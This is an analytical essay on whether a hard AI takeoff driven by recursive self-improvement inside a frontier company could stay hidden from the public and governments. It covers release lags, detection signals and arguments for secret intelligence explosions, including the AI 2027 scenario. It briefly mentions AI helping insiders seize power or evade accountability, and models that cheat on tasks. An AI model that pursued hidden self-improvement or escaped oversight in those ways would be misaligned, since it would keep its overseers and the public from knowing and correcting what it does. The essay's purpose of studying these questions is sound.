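# Would the Public and Governments Learn of a Hard AI Takeoff Inside a Private Company?

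## What is a hard takeoff, and what would it mean to learn of one?

A hard takeoff is a rise in artificial intelligence from roughly human level to far beyond it within days to months, too fast for governments and other institutions to respond as they normally would. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) contrasts it with a soft takeoff, which is slower and more incremental and has no runaway cycle of self-improvement. As far as anyone outside the AI companies knows, no hard takeoff has happened. If one did, it would probably begin inside one of those companies, and a few employees and perhaps the AI systems themselves would notice first.

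The argument behind the idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). He was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it.

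Good left open how fast this would happen. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, his fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The definition of a hard takeoff given above overlaps his fast and moderate classes. It is closer to the definition used by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, whose fast takeoff lasts months, weeks or days.

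A takeoff within minutes, hours or days now looks doubtful. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call it very unlikely because computing power is limited and training a new leading model takes about three months. They write that the transition would last months even under very aggressive assumptions.

Even months are a short time for a legislature. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the past century's technology arrives on the same dates, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A hard takeoff would feel much like that to the people living through it, because faster research would not speed up human thought or the schedules of institutions.

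### How the loop would run

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes two broad kinds of work needed to build a leading AI model. Engineers write the code, set up the computing infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

Suppose a company trains a model that can do a fair part of AI research. The company runs many copies of it, and the copies find better training algorithms, produce better data and cut the cost of running models. The company uses those improvements to build the next model, which is better at research and cheaper to run, so the company can afford more copies of it. Then the cycle starts again. When AI systems design and build their successors with people doing less and less of the work, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

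In a weak version of this, programmers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. The full version has not arrived, at least in public. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found in October that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. In September, Anthropic had said that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

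A loop of this kind can speed up or fizzle out. Bostrom put the matter as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement is optimization power, the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. Once AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power grows along with the system's own ability. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and every doubling takes as long as the last. For growth to be faster than exponential, each round of improvement has to make the next one come sooner.

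Davidson and colleagues try to measure this condition by estimating *r*, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles for each doubling of the research effort behind it. Each doubling in quality comes faster than the last if *r* is above 1, and slower if it is below 1. They estimate *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

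A toy calculation illustrates these numbers. It assumes that AI does all the research, that its research output rises in proportion to the quality of its software, that nothing else slows progress, and that software quality first doubles in three months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.2, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take about nineteen months. With *r* at 3.6, they take under eight months. With *r* at 0.8, the tenth doubling alone takes more than fourteen months.

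So progress can accelerate without being a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff needs either a high *r* or a large one-off jump in speed when AI takes over the work from people. Davidson and colleagues allow for a jump of between twofold and a hundredfold. Some of that jump could come early. METR (2026), which tests the most capable models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

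### The case against

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Very fast growth would have to continue until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and showing that this is possible does little to show that it is likely. Many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. For example, a famous 1960 model extrapolated the population growth of its day and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

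Bottlenecks are the most concrete of Thorstad's worries. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not speed up at all, the whole process goes only ten times faster. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company could have AI do the reviewing too, with some loss of human oversight. Computing power is harder to add. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, electricity and time, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips may spend much of their day waiting for results. Anthropic lists chip fabrication, the expansion of electricity grids and the supply of computing power among the things that could hold progress back.

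Diminishing returns to research don't necessarily rule out an explosion, because ideas can get steadily harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first, and cites computer chips as a prime example. Keeping up their pace of improvement from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research effort, or a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about twenty-one times over the same period, so each doubling of effort produced around five doublings of capacity. Davidson and colleagues also give a figure of about five for hardware research.

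Thorstad replies that growth in transistors is not the same as growth in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count as output. Acceleration looks plausible if output is measured in computing efficiency. But "intelligence" has no agreed unit, and Thorstad is right that nobody has shown it to rise with computing efficiency over many orders of magnitude.

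An older objection comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If Google made web search 10% faster, its own staff, who spend perhaps 0.5% of their working time searching, would save 0.05% of their time. Most products help very little with their makers' own work. This objection has weakened more than the others, because a model that writes code and runs experiments does help with an AI company's work, and each generation helps more.

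None of this settles the matter, and specialists still disagree. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that plateaus early. Participants broadly agreed, though, that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI keeps speeding up research while people stay in control of it.

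### Three kinds of explosion

AI could improve more than software. Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of the industry has to take part.

| Kind | What AI improves | Main delays | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data, training methods | Training new models (months) | about 50% |
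| AI technology | Software and chip design | Fitting new technology into factories and printing new chips (many months) | about 75% |
| Full stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Building new factories (years) | about 90% |

The percentages are rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation or war. They rise down the table because each kind adds another feedback loop to the one above it. The potential for suddenness falls down the table, and a full-stack explosion, though the most likely to accelerate eventually, is the slowest to start.

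The software explosion matters most for secrecy because it needs only the chips a company already has and could take place among people who all work for the same employer. An explosion that needed new factories would involve suppliers, builders and power companies in several countries. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a software explosion could raise the effective computing power behind AI by about twelve orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits.

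### Inside the company

That employer would be a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Outsiders know mostly these companies' products. But the feedback loop depends on internal deployment, which is a company's own use of the models it makes, whether or not it releases them.

AI companies routinely deploy models internally. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often begin working with new models before their public release, and one employee at the workshop described using in-house AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output marks Claude Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for public release. Sarma and colleagues describe internally deployed models as having insider-level access to a developer's most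 sensitive code, data and models.

The release lag is the time between when a capability first exists inside a company and when outsiders can use it, or at least hear of it. The same lag leaves the public further behind as progress speeds up. A two-month lag leaves the public half a doubling behind if capability doubles every four months, but about four doublings behind if it doubles every two weeks.

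### What there is to learn, and who might learn it

"Learning of a hard takeoff" could mean several things. The weakest is learning that a model exists, through a leaked name or an announcement. That would be very weak evidence of a takeoff, since companies train new models all the time.

Learning what the model can do requires access to it, or test results from a trusted source with access. Tests also have limits. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people at least sixteen hours, which was near the top of what METR could measure without writing new tasks.

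A takeoff is hard if it is fast, and even a perfect test can't measure speed if it is run only once. An outsider would need measurements from several dates, close enough together to show a change of pace. The result can be expressed as an acceleration factor, the number of times faster capability is growing than in some earlier period. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four, which gives a factor of about 1.75. Outsiders lack equivalent figures from inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

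Someone could have all those numbers and still not know what they imply. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the argument between those who expect acceleration and those who expect a plateau, because each side would interpret the same figures through its own assumptions about how AI research works. Companies also define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any contribution by AI to its own improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process, so a company could truthfully announce it and listeners would still not know which it meant. Even employees who see all the data may disagree about whether they are looking at a takeoff or a temporary run of good results.

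It also matters who learns of a hard takeoff. The company's home government can question its executives, pass laws that bind it and receive information in confidence, and it might know a good deal without telling anyone. For most frontier developers that government is the United States, where Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen first.

Other governments are worse placed, and how much worse depends on the kind of explosion. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all help make advanced chips, so an explosion that relied on improving chip technology would need their industries and give them some influence over it. A software explosion would need nothing from them, and they would depend on what the company published, what Washington chose to share and what their own intelligence services could find out.

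The public has the fewest ways to find out, but by the companies' own account it has a claim to know. OpenAI said in September 2026 that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". Voters could hardly make an informed choice about a process that only the company and a few officials knew was under way.

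## How much of what happens inside an AI company can be seen from outside?

Outsiders usually learn of a new AI capability some months after the company does. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the company announces it publicly. He listed no cases to support the guess, but enough dated cases now exist for a rough check.

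In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Severin Field (2026) cites GPT-4 as a precedent because OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing the model in 2023.

The cases from 2026 are less clear-cut because companies announced models that most people could not yet use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, and most people had to wait until June for a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. Safety reporting also lagged. Anthropic's February risk report covered nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, so, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out, it did not apply to Mythos Preview. In the autumn, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, with the top score on a new benchmark index, when nobody outside the company could try it, as Zvi Mowshowitz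 noted in *AI #192*.

The best recent evidence of how long the public waits to hear about new models comes from an assessment of Anthropic that METR published on November 5. It covered three unreleased models that had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public therefore heard of them roughly one to four months after their training ended. These are minimum figures, since staff can test a model before its training ends.

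AI companies have sometimes published mathematical results well before releasing the models that produced them. According to Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of a new method for a famous logic problem on October 16, and the company published the method by the end of the month. The public learned within about two weeks that an AI could do this, though they could not use the model.

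So Kokotajlo's range looks about right for the lag before release to ordinary users and somewhat long for the lag before first news. But the sample is skewed, because a lag can only be measured once it has ended, and the average leaves out any model that nobody outside has heard of. METR's list also includes an Anthropic model from 2022 that remains unreleased.

### Will companies hold more back?

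Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at frontier developers, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Field and colleagues recruited seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and referrals.

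In the summary, 17 of the 25 people interviewed expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. In the detailed results, 20 people gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or expected a mixture. The 17 probably include people who expected companies to hold back only partly, so ten out of twenty is the safer figure to quote.

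Participants thought companies would want to hold models back to keep an advantage over rivals and save scarce computing power for their own research, but would also need the revenue from releasing them. One startup founder said, "Holding a model back is expensive."

These interviews are weak evidence for a forecast. The sample was not random, most people invited did not take part, and Claude sorted the answers into categories that one author had devised. The interviews also predate Mythos Preview. Events since then have mostly favoured the majority view, and Field adds that the US government temporarily suspended access to Claude Mythos, which suggests that governments as well as companies can lengthen the lag. When participants spoke of internal use, they generally meant that the public would not have access, though government agencies might.

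The mixed answers may matter most for outsiders. One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it private, and sell smaller models trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. Such a company could release something new every month without outsiders knowing how far ahead its best internal model was.

### The hidden lead

Since the same lag leaves outsiders further behind as progress speeds up, it helps to express the gap in months of progress at the old rate:

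hidden lead = release lag × acceleration factor

If the public learns of advances six months late and progress runs at twice the old rate, the company is ahead of what the public knows by 12 months of progress at the old rate. At ten times the old rate, it is ahead by five years of such progress.

| Release lag | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 30 months |
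| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 90 months |

The factor must be averaged over the whole lag. If it rose steadily from 2 to 10 during a six-month lag, the average would be 6 and the hidden lead would be 36 months. Outsiders who knew only the old factor would calculate a lead of 12 months, which is two years too short. At a factor of 10, a company would have to cut its lag to about eighteen days to limit the hidden lead to six months.

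So far the hidden lead looks modest. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, the public's lag of one to four months equals roughly two to eight months of progress at the earlier pace. The public was about as far behind before GPT-4, when the lag was longer but progress was slower.

Outsiders have to estimate the acceleration factor as well as the lag, and they have estimated it reasonably well but interpreted it badly. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, but it made the single-jump explanation untenable. Informed people had guessed low: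 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI acceleration, had expected a factor of just 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

At OpenAI, the inside and outside estimates are closer. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, and some of the difference may come from the different start dates.

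Data from inside AI companies can also make progress look slower than it does from outside. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted. If Naam is right, outsiders who extrapolate from benchmarks could think a takeoff is under way when people inside the company see a useful but unreliable assistant.

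### How much should one signal count?

When a company publishes nothing, outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, most of which also have ordinary causes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a takeoff is under way at some company, then sees a signal that is three times as likely during a takeoff as at other times. The signal triples the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which raises the probability to about 14%, so a takeoff is still unlikely even after a fairly good signal.

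If the signals were independent, a second one of the same strength would raise the figure to about 32%, and a third to about 59%. If all three had the same cause, such as one new data centre, the analyst should count them as one signal and stay near 14%. A signal that is equally likely with or without a takeoff should not change the estimate, however dramatic it looks.

### Chips, electricity and rented computers

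Chip purchases are probably the most closely watched measure of an AI company's ambitions, but they would be nearly useless at first for detecting a software explosion, which needs no new chips. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the pace of progress roughly doubled while METR was confident that training computing power had not started growing any faster. Even a perfect count of Anthropic's training chips would have shown no matching change.

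Some sceptics dispute this lesson. They note that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its capabilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee. This is compatible with METR's finding, because spending can grow very fast without its growth speeding up. But if the sceptics are right that the spending explains the gains in capability, chips deserve more weight than that finding implies.

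A sudden jump in chip purchases would be hard to interpret, because a company in a takeoff would want more chips, but so would any company struggling to serve its customers. Anthropic recently got a $63 billion debt deal to pay for TPUs, Google's AI chips, according to Mowshowitz.

Satellite images can show a data centre being built, along with its cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity use gives an idea of how heavily the site is being used. Neither would need to change much in a software explosion, because a chip draws similar power whether it is serving customers, training a model or running an automated researcher. In principle, a company that switched its chips from serving customers to research might show flatter electricity demand through the night, since customer use falls overnight and research agents can keep running. But training runs also draw steady power, and companies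 have good reason to fill quiet hours with other work.

Contracts for rented computing are a little more promising. A company that found its AI could do valuable research would want more computing power at once. Renting is quicker than building, so the company might pay unusual prices for short contracts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has discussed an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years as AI systems bid for it. A takeoff should make the bidding fierce, but a popular product, late chip deliveries or investors with too much money could do so just as easily. Cloud providers would know more than the public, since they can see how heavily a customer uses their machines, even if they cannot see what for.

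These signs would be much more useful for detecting an explosion that needed new chip designs or factories. For a software explosion, an analyst should count them together as one weak signal, because a single expansion plan can produce them all.

### Accounts and hiring

The clearest public warning so far came from Anthropic's amended S-1, the registration statement in which a company must describe its business and risks before selling shares in the United States. In the early November filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that overall progress must be running at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must plausibly be the reason. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see its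 unredacted findings, thinks Anthropic had already met the threshold.

In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa, 2026). Three months later, the company had changed its wording from "not yet" to "imminently".

Outsiders can read a filing like this directly, which makes it more useful than satellite photographs, but the company may have other reasons for what it discloses. Lawyers put remote risks into an S-1 because shareholders can sue over the ones left out, and a company about to sell shares may benefit if investors think its technology is extraordinary.

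Ordinary financial figures are less helpful. A software explosion might appear in a company's accounts as research costs that rise without a matching rise in sales, but an expensive failure could look the same. The figures also come out late. A listed American company reports every quarter and then has weeks to file, so an event that began early in a quarter could run for about four months before it affected any published figures. A private company need not publish accounts at all.

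Outsiders can tell from hiring and investment what an AI company is trying to do, but they can't tell much about whether it has succeeded. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up with the same aim.

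From outside, a takeoff might look like a hiring freeze. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A company whose staff value agents that highly could stop recruiting and lose little. But companies also freeze hiring to save money, and an early takeoff could increase recruitment in some areas. The safety and alignment work that OpenAI's staff documented grew by 77% from January to September, partly because of new hires.

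### Silence

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to say so.

Missing papers were a clue to secret work because physicists normally published everything. AI companies already withhold details, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. Silence about methods is now normal, so outsiders can learn little from it. In a software explosion, the missing papers would be about training algorithms, which companies already keep to themselves for commercial reasons.

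Outsiders could learn more from a company's silence if it had been publishing regular reports and then stopped, and OpenAI has started such a series. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A follow-up on November 18, also called *Research acceleration*, reports that between March and October the share of research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

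Those figures describe research that has sped up while people remain closely involved. According to iXBT, staff told OpenAI that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from humans. The figures are also uncertain, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved. Still, if the 46% rose to 90% one month and the reports then stopped, many people would notice. The company might have stopped for an ordinary reason, such as a lawsuit or a change of management, but it would have to give a reason. OpenAI wants a law that requires AI companies to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement.

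### The pace and price of releases

If a company keeps releasing its models during a software explosion, each new one should come after a shorter gap, be a bigger improvement, or both. Mythos Preview looked like an example. The LessWrong essay *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* estimated that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months.

Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives three more mundane explanations than an acceleration. One data point could be a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and may have just caught up. Or the company may have done an unusually large training run, which would bring progress forward at a pace it could not sustain. The price supports this last explanation, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and so was perhaps five times as large.

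In the spring, nobody outside the company could tell whether the acceleration would last. A lasting acceleration became the better explanation only after months of further data, much of it from models the public had never seen. A hiring spree, new data or one big breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it continued, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In a hard takeoff, evidence that took months to gather would come too late.

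Quick releases can also have commercial causes. Gemini 4 Carbon came out only two weeks after its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, but a company trying to catch up with its rivals would also release models quickly. Prices are just as hard to interpret. Better software makes a model cheaper to run, but a company can keep the savings as profit, and may even raise prices because it would rather use the chips itself.

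A slowdown in releases might be the worse sign. Two of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said that companies keeping models to themselves would be a milestone on the way to automated AI research, and they said this before being asked about internal use. But a company also releases less when its latest training run has failed.

### Computing power taken from customers

A company that valued research above sales would start to ration customers' access to its AI, perhaps through tighter usage limits, slower answers or higher prices. Such rationing fits a software explosion well, and it is one of the few signs that millions of people could observe directly.

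OpenAI's figures give an idea of when a company's internal use of AI might become visible from outside. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 in October, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. At a hypothetical company with 1,000 such researchers and sales of $100 million a day, the researchers would use at least $3.3 million of computing a day, or about 3% of sales, which no customer would notice. If that use kept growing by 62% a month, it would reach a third of sales in about five months, and customers would probably notice.

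Customers might not see any rationing when a company moves chips to research, because the cost of running a model falls in a software explosion. If the company's agents made its models three times cheaper to run, it could serve the same customers with a third of the chips and use the rest for research without anyone outside noticing. Companies also ration access when demand grows faster than they can add machines, which has been the usual reason so far.

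Companies can accidentally reveal a little about their internal use of AI. OpenAI's September report included a chart showing that researchers' spending on agents began to rise sharply in late July. 0dev's *Inside OpenAI how AI coding agents accelerate internal research* reports that the programmer Simon Willison speculated that staff had just got access to GPT-6 Astra, which was then unreleased. Outsiders could only make this guess more than a month after the increase.

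### Results from models nobody can use

In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The computer-checked proof was at first 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

Proofs like this are the best capability evidence that outsiders can get without access to the company. Anyone with the right software can check one, so nobody has to take the company's word for it. A proof from an unreleased model also sets a lower limit on what the company's AI can do, which counting chips cannot. The October algorithm for 3-SAT showed that an internal Claude model could do original work at the highest level of theoretical computer science.

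The speed of AI progress is harder to infer from such results, though a long series of them helps. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong in December 2026 by the user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year, so the annual rate had risen sixteenfold.

That is not an acceleration factor of 16, because if many problems are similarly difficult, a model that improves steadily will solve none of them for years and then many at once. A company can also raise the count by spending more computing power on mathematics, and it has a reason to, since the results make excellent publicity. Outsiders who see only the finished proof don't know how many attempts failed or what the successful one cost. Proving theorems is also different from choosing good experiments in AI research,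 where OpenAI's staff still think they have better judgement than their agents.

A burst of results from unreleased models is therefore strong evidence of high capability and moderate evidence of acceleration. An absence of such results would be much weaker evidence against either, because a company in the middle of a software explosion might have better uses for its chips than number theory, and it could leave any proofs it did find unpublished.

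## Could a company keep a takeoff secret?

A company could probably hide a takeoff from the public for some months if only a few dozen people knew about it. It would probably fail if a thousand people knew, and it would struggle to hide the takeoff from its own government or a capable foreign intelligence service. Outside signs such as chip orders and prices are too weak to show whether a takeoff is happening, so secrecy depends heavily on whether the company's leaders want it and whether the people who know keep quiet.

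### The argument for a secret explosion

Several authors have argued that an intelligence explosion could run its course before outsiders knew of it. Their arguments rest on much the same premises:

1. AI systems will become able to do most AI research, and progress will then be so fast that a few months are enough to produce extremely powerful AI.
2. During those months the company will need few people and little new hardware.
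3. The company's leaders will have good reasons to say nothing.
4. Outsiders will have no regular way to examine models that the company uses only internally.
5. An employee who tries to raise the alarm will find it hard to convince anyone.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends all of these and concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning.

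Kokotajlo goes further in his essay for the AI Futures Project and expects secrecy by default, with only a few teams, the company's leadership and its security staff knowing what the latest systems can do. Companies already know about new capabilities months before the public does, and he expects them to tighten security and keep other staff out of sensitive projects. Automated research would also need fewer people than Dragonfly and Maven, two contentious Google projects that became public in 2018.

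*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) is a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It concludes that a software explosion may produce no visible warning if the company keeps the results to itself, because it needs no new hardware.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the scale with an AI system that raises yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so that a company makes a year's normal progress in six months. This speedup was hypothetical in 2025, but Anthropic's benchmark scores have since begun to rise almost twice as fast as before. The public knows this largely because Anthropic let METR investigate.

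The agreement among these authors is weak evidence, because they draw on one another. Kokotajlo co-wrote the best-known scenario of a secret takeoff, and Stix and colleagues cite it.

### Who would find out first

That scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month.

| Month in the story | What happens | Who learns of it |
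|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress | The immediate team, leadership, security staff, a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies |
| February | OpenBrain briefs the government, and China steals Agent-2 | The National Security Council, the Defense Department and China's leaders |
| May | OpenBrain demonstrates an early Agent-3 | The President and advisers |
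| July | OpenBrain announces human-level AI and releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini | The public, in part |
| August | Washington shares information and limited access to Agent-3 | Its closest intelligence allies |
| October | A whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 | The public, Congress and other governments |

The dates in AI 2027 are fictional, and the forecasts behind them have since moved later, but the order in which people find out is instructive. Chinese spies know months before America's allies do. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with British government testers before deployment, but it counted only public release as deployment, so the British government isn't told. Congress learns about Agent-4 from a newspaper.

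The public doesn't hear of Agent-4 until about a month after OpenBrain builds it. By then, algorithmic progress is fifty times its old pace, so a month's delay leaves the public unaware of about as much progress as used to take four years.

OpenBrain briefs the government early because only the executive branch can stop it. Kokotajlo makes the same argument about real companies, and thinks it would hold even for leaders who meant harm. If they hid the project from the President and an employee revealed it, the White House might shut it down. If they had already asked the President for help keeping the technology from China, the President would see the employee as a traitor. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the company expects the President to take its side. Leaders who feared nationalisation more than exposure would have reason to tell Washington as little as possible.

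### Reasons to hide it, and reasons not to

A company's most obvious reason for secrecy is its rivals. If they learned that its AI was speeding up its own development, they might put all their resources into catching up. They could also study and use whatever the company released. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to hold back their best models as the reward for being first grows.

Theft is another worry, because a foreign state that stole an AI capable of doing AI research could close most of the gap at once. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues against developing models in secret, but acknowledges that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft.

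Leaders may also fear that public alarm about lost jobs or catastrophe could lead their own government to slow the company down, close it or take it over. Some leaders may want power. Stix and colleagues describe an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's newest system and slowly start using it for their own ends. Kokotajlo adds that people who made reckless decisions early on might want to avoid standing trial for them, and might ask their AI how.

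Companies have been fairly open until now because they needed capital, customers and recruits. Investors want to see users and revenue, and a famous product attracts good staff. According to the forum post, some founders also enjoy building in public. Political support can also depend on openness, at least towards officials. In *AI 2027*, rivals lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain, but they fail because OpenBrain has already won over the President.

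Most of these reasons weaken once AI does the research. A company that can run more AI workers needs fewer recruits, and it may gain more from using its best model in the laboratory than from selling it. Capital is harder to do without. The forum post's guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and its examples of privately funded projects of that size are the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion at current values) and the Gorgon gas project ($54 billion). Anthropic's debt deal for Google's chips falls within the same range. Investors have also put billions into Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans no product before superintelligence.

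The need for funding alone probably wouldn't force a company to reveal its best model. But large lenders ask what they are funding, and each one that gets an honest answer then knows the secret too.

The company could also keep selling weaker models and explain away anything that looked odd. The forum post suggests that a company might say its new model cheats on tasks too often to release yet, or that it is cutting staff to raise the average level of talent. Both explanations would be hard to disprove because companies sometimes delay models and dismiss people for those reasons.

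### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would be bad for humanity because it would set off a race that someone careless or power-hungry would win. He changed his mind because he now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing even if the public doesn't. If he is right, secrecy does little to slow the race and mainly keeps the public ignorant.

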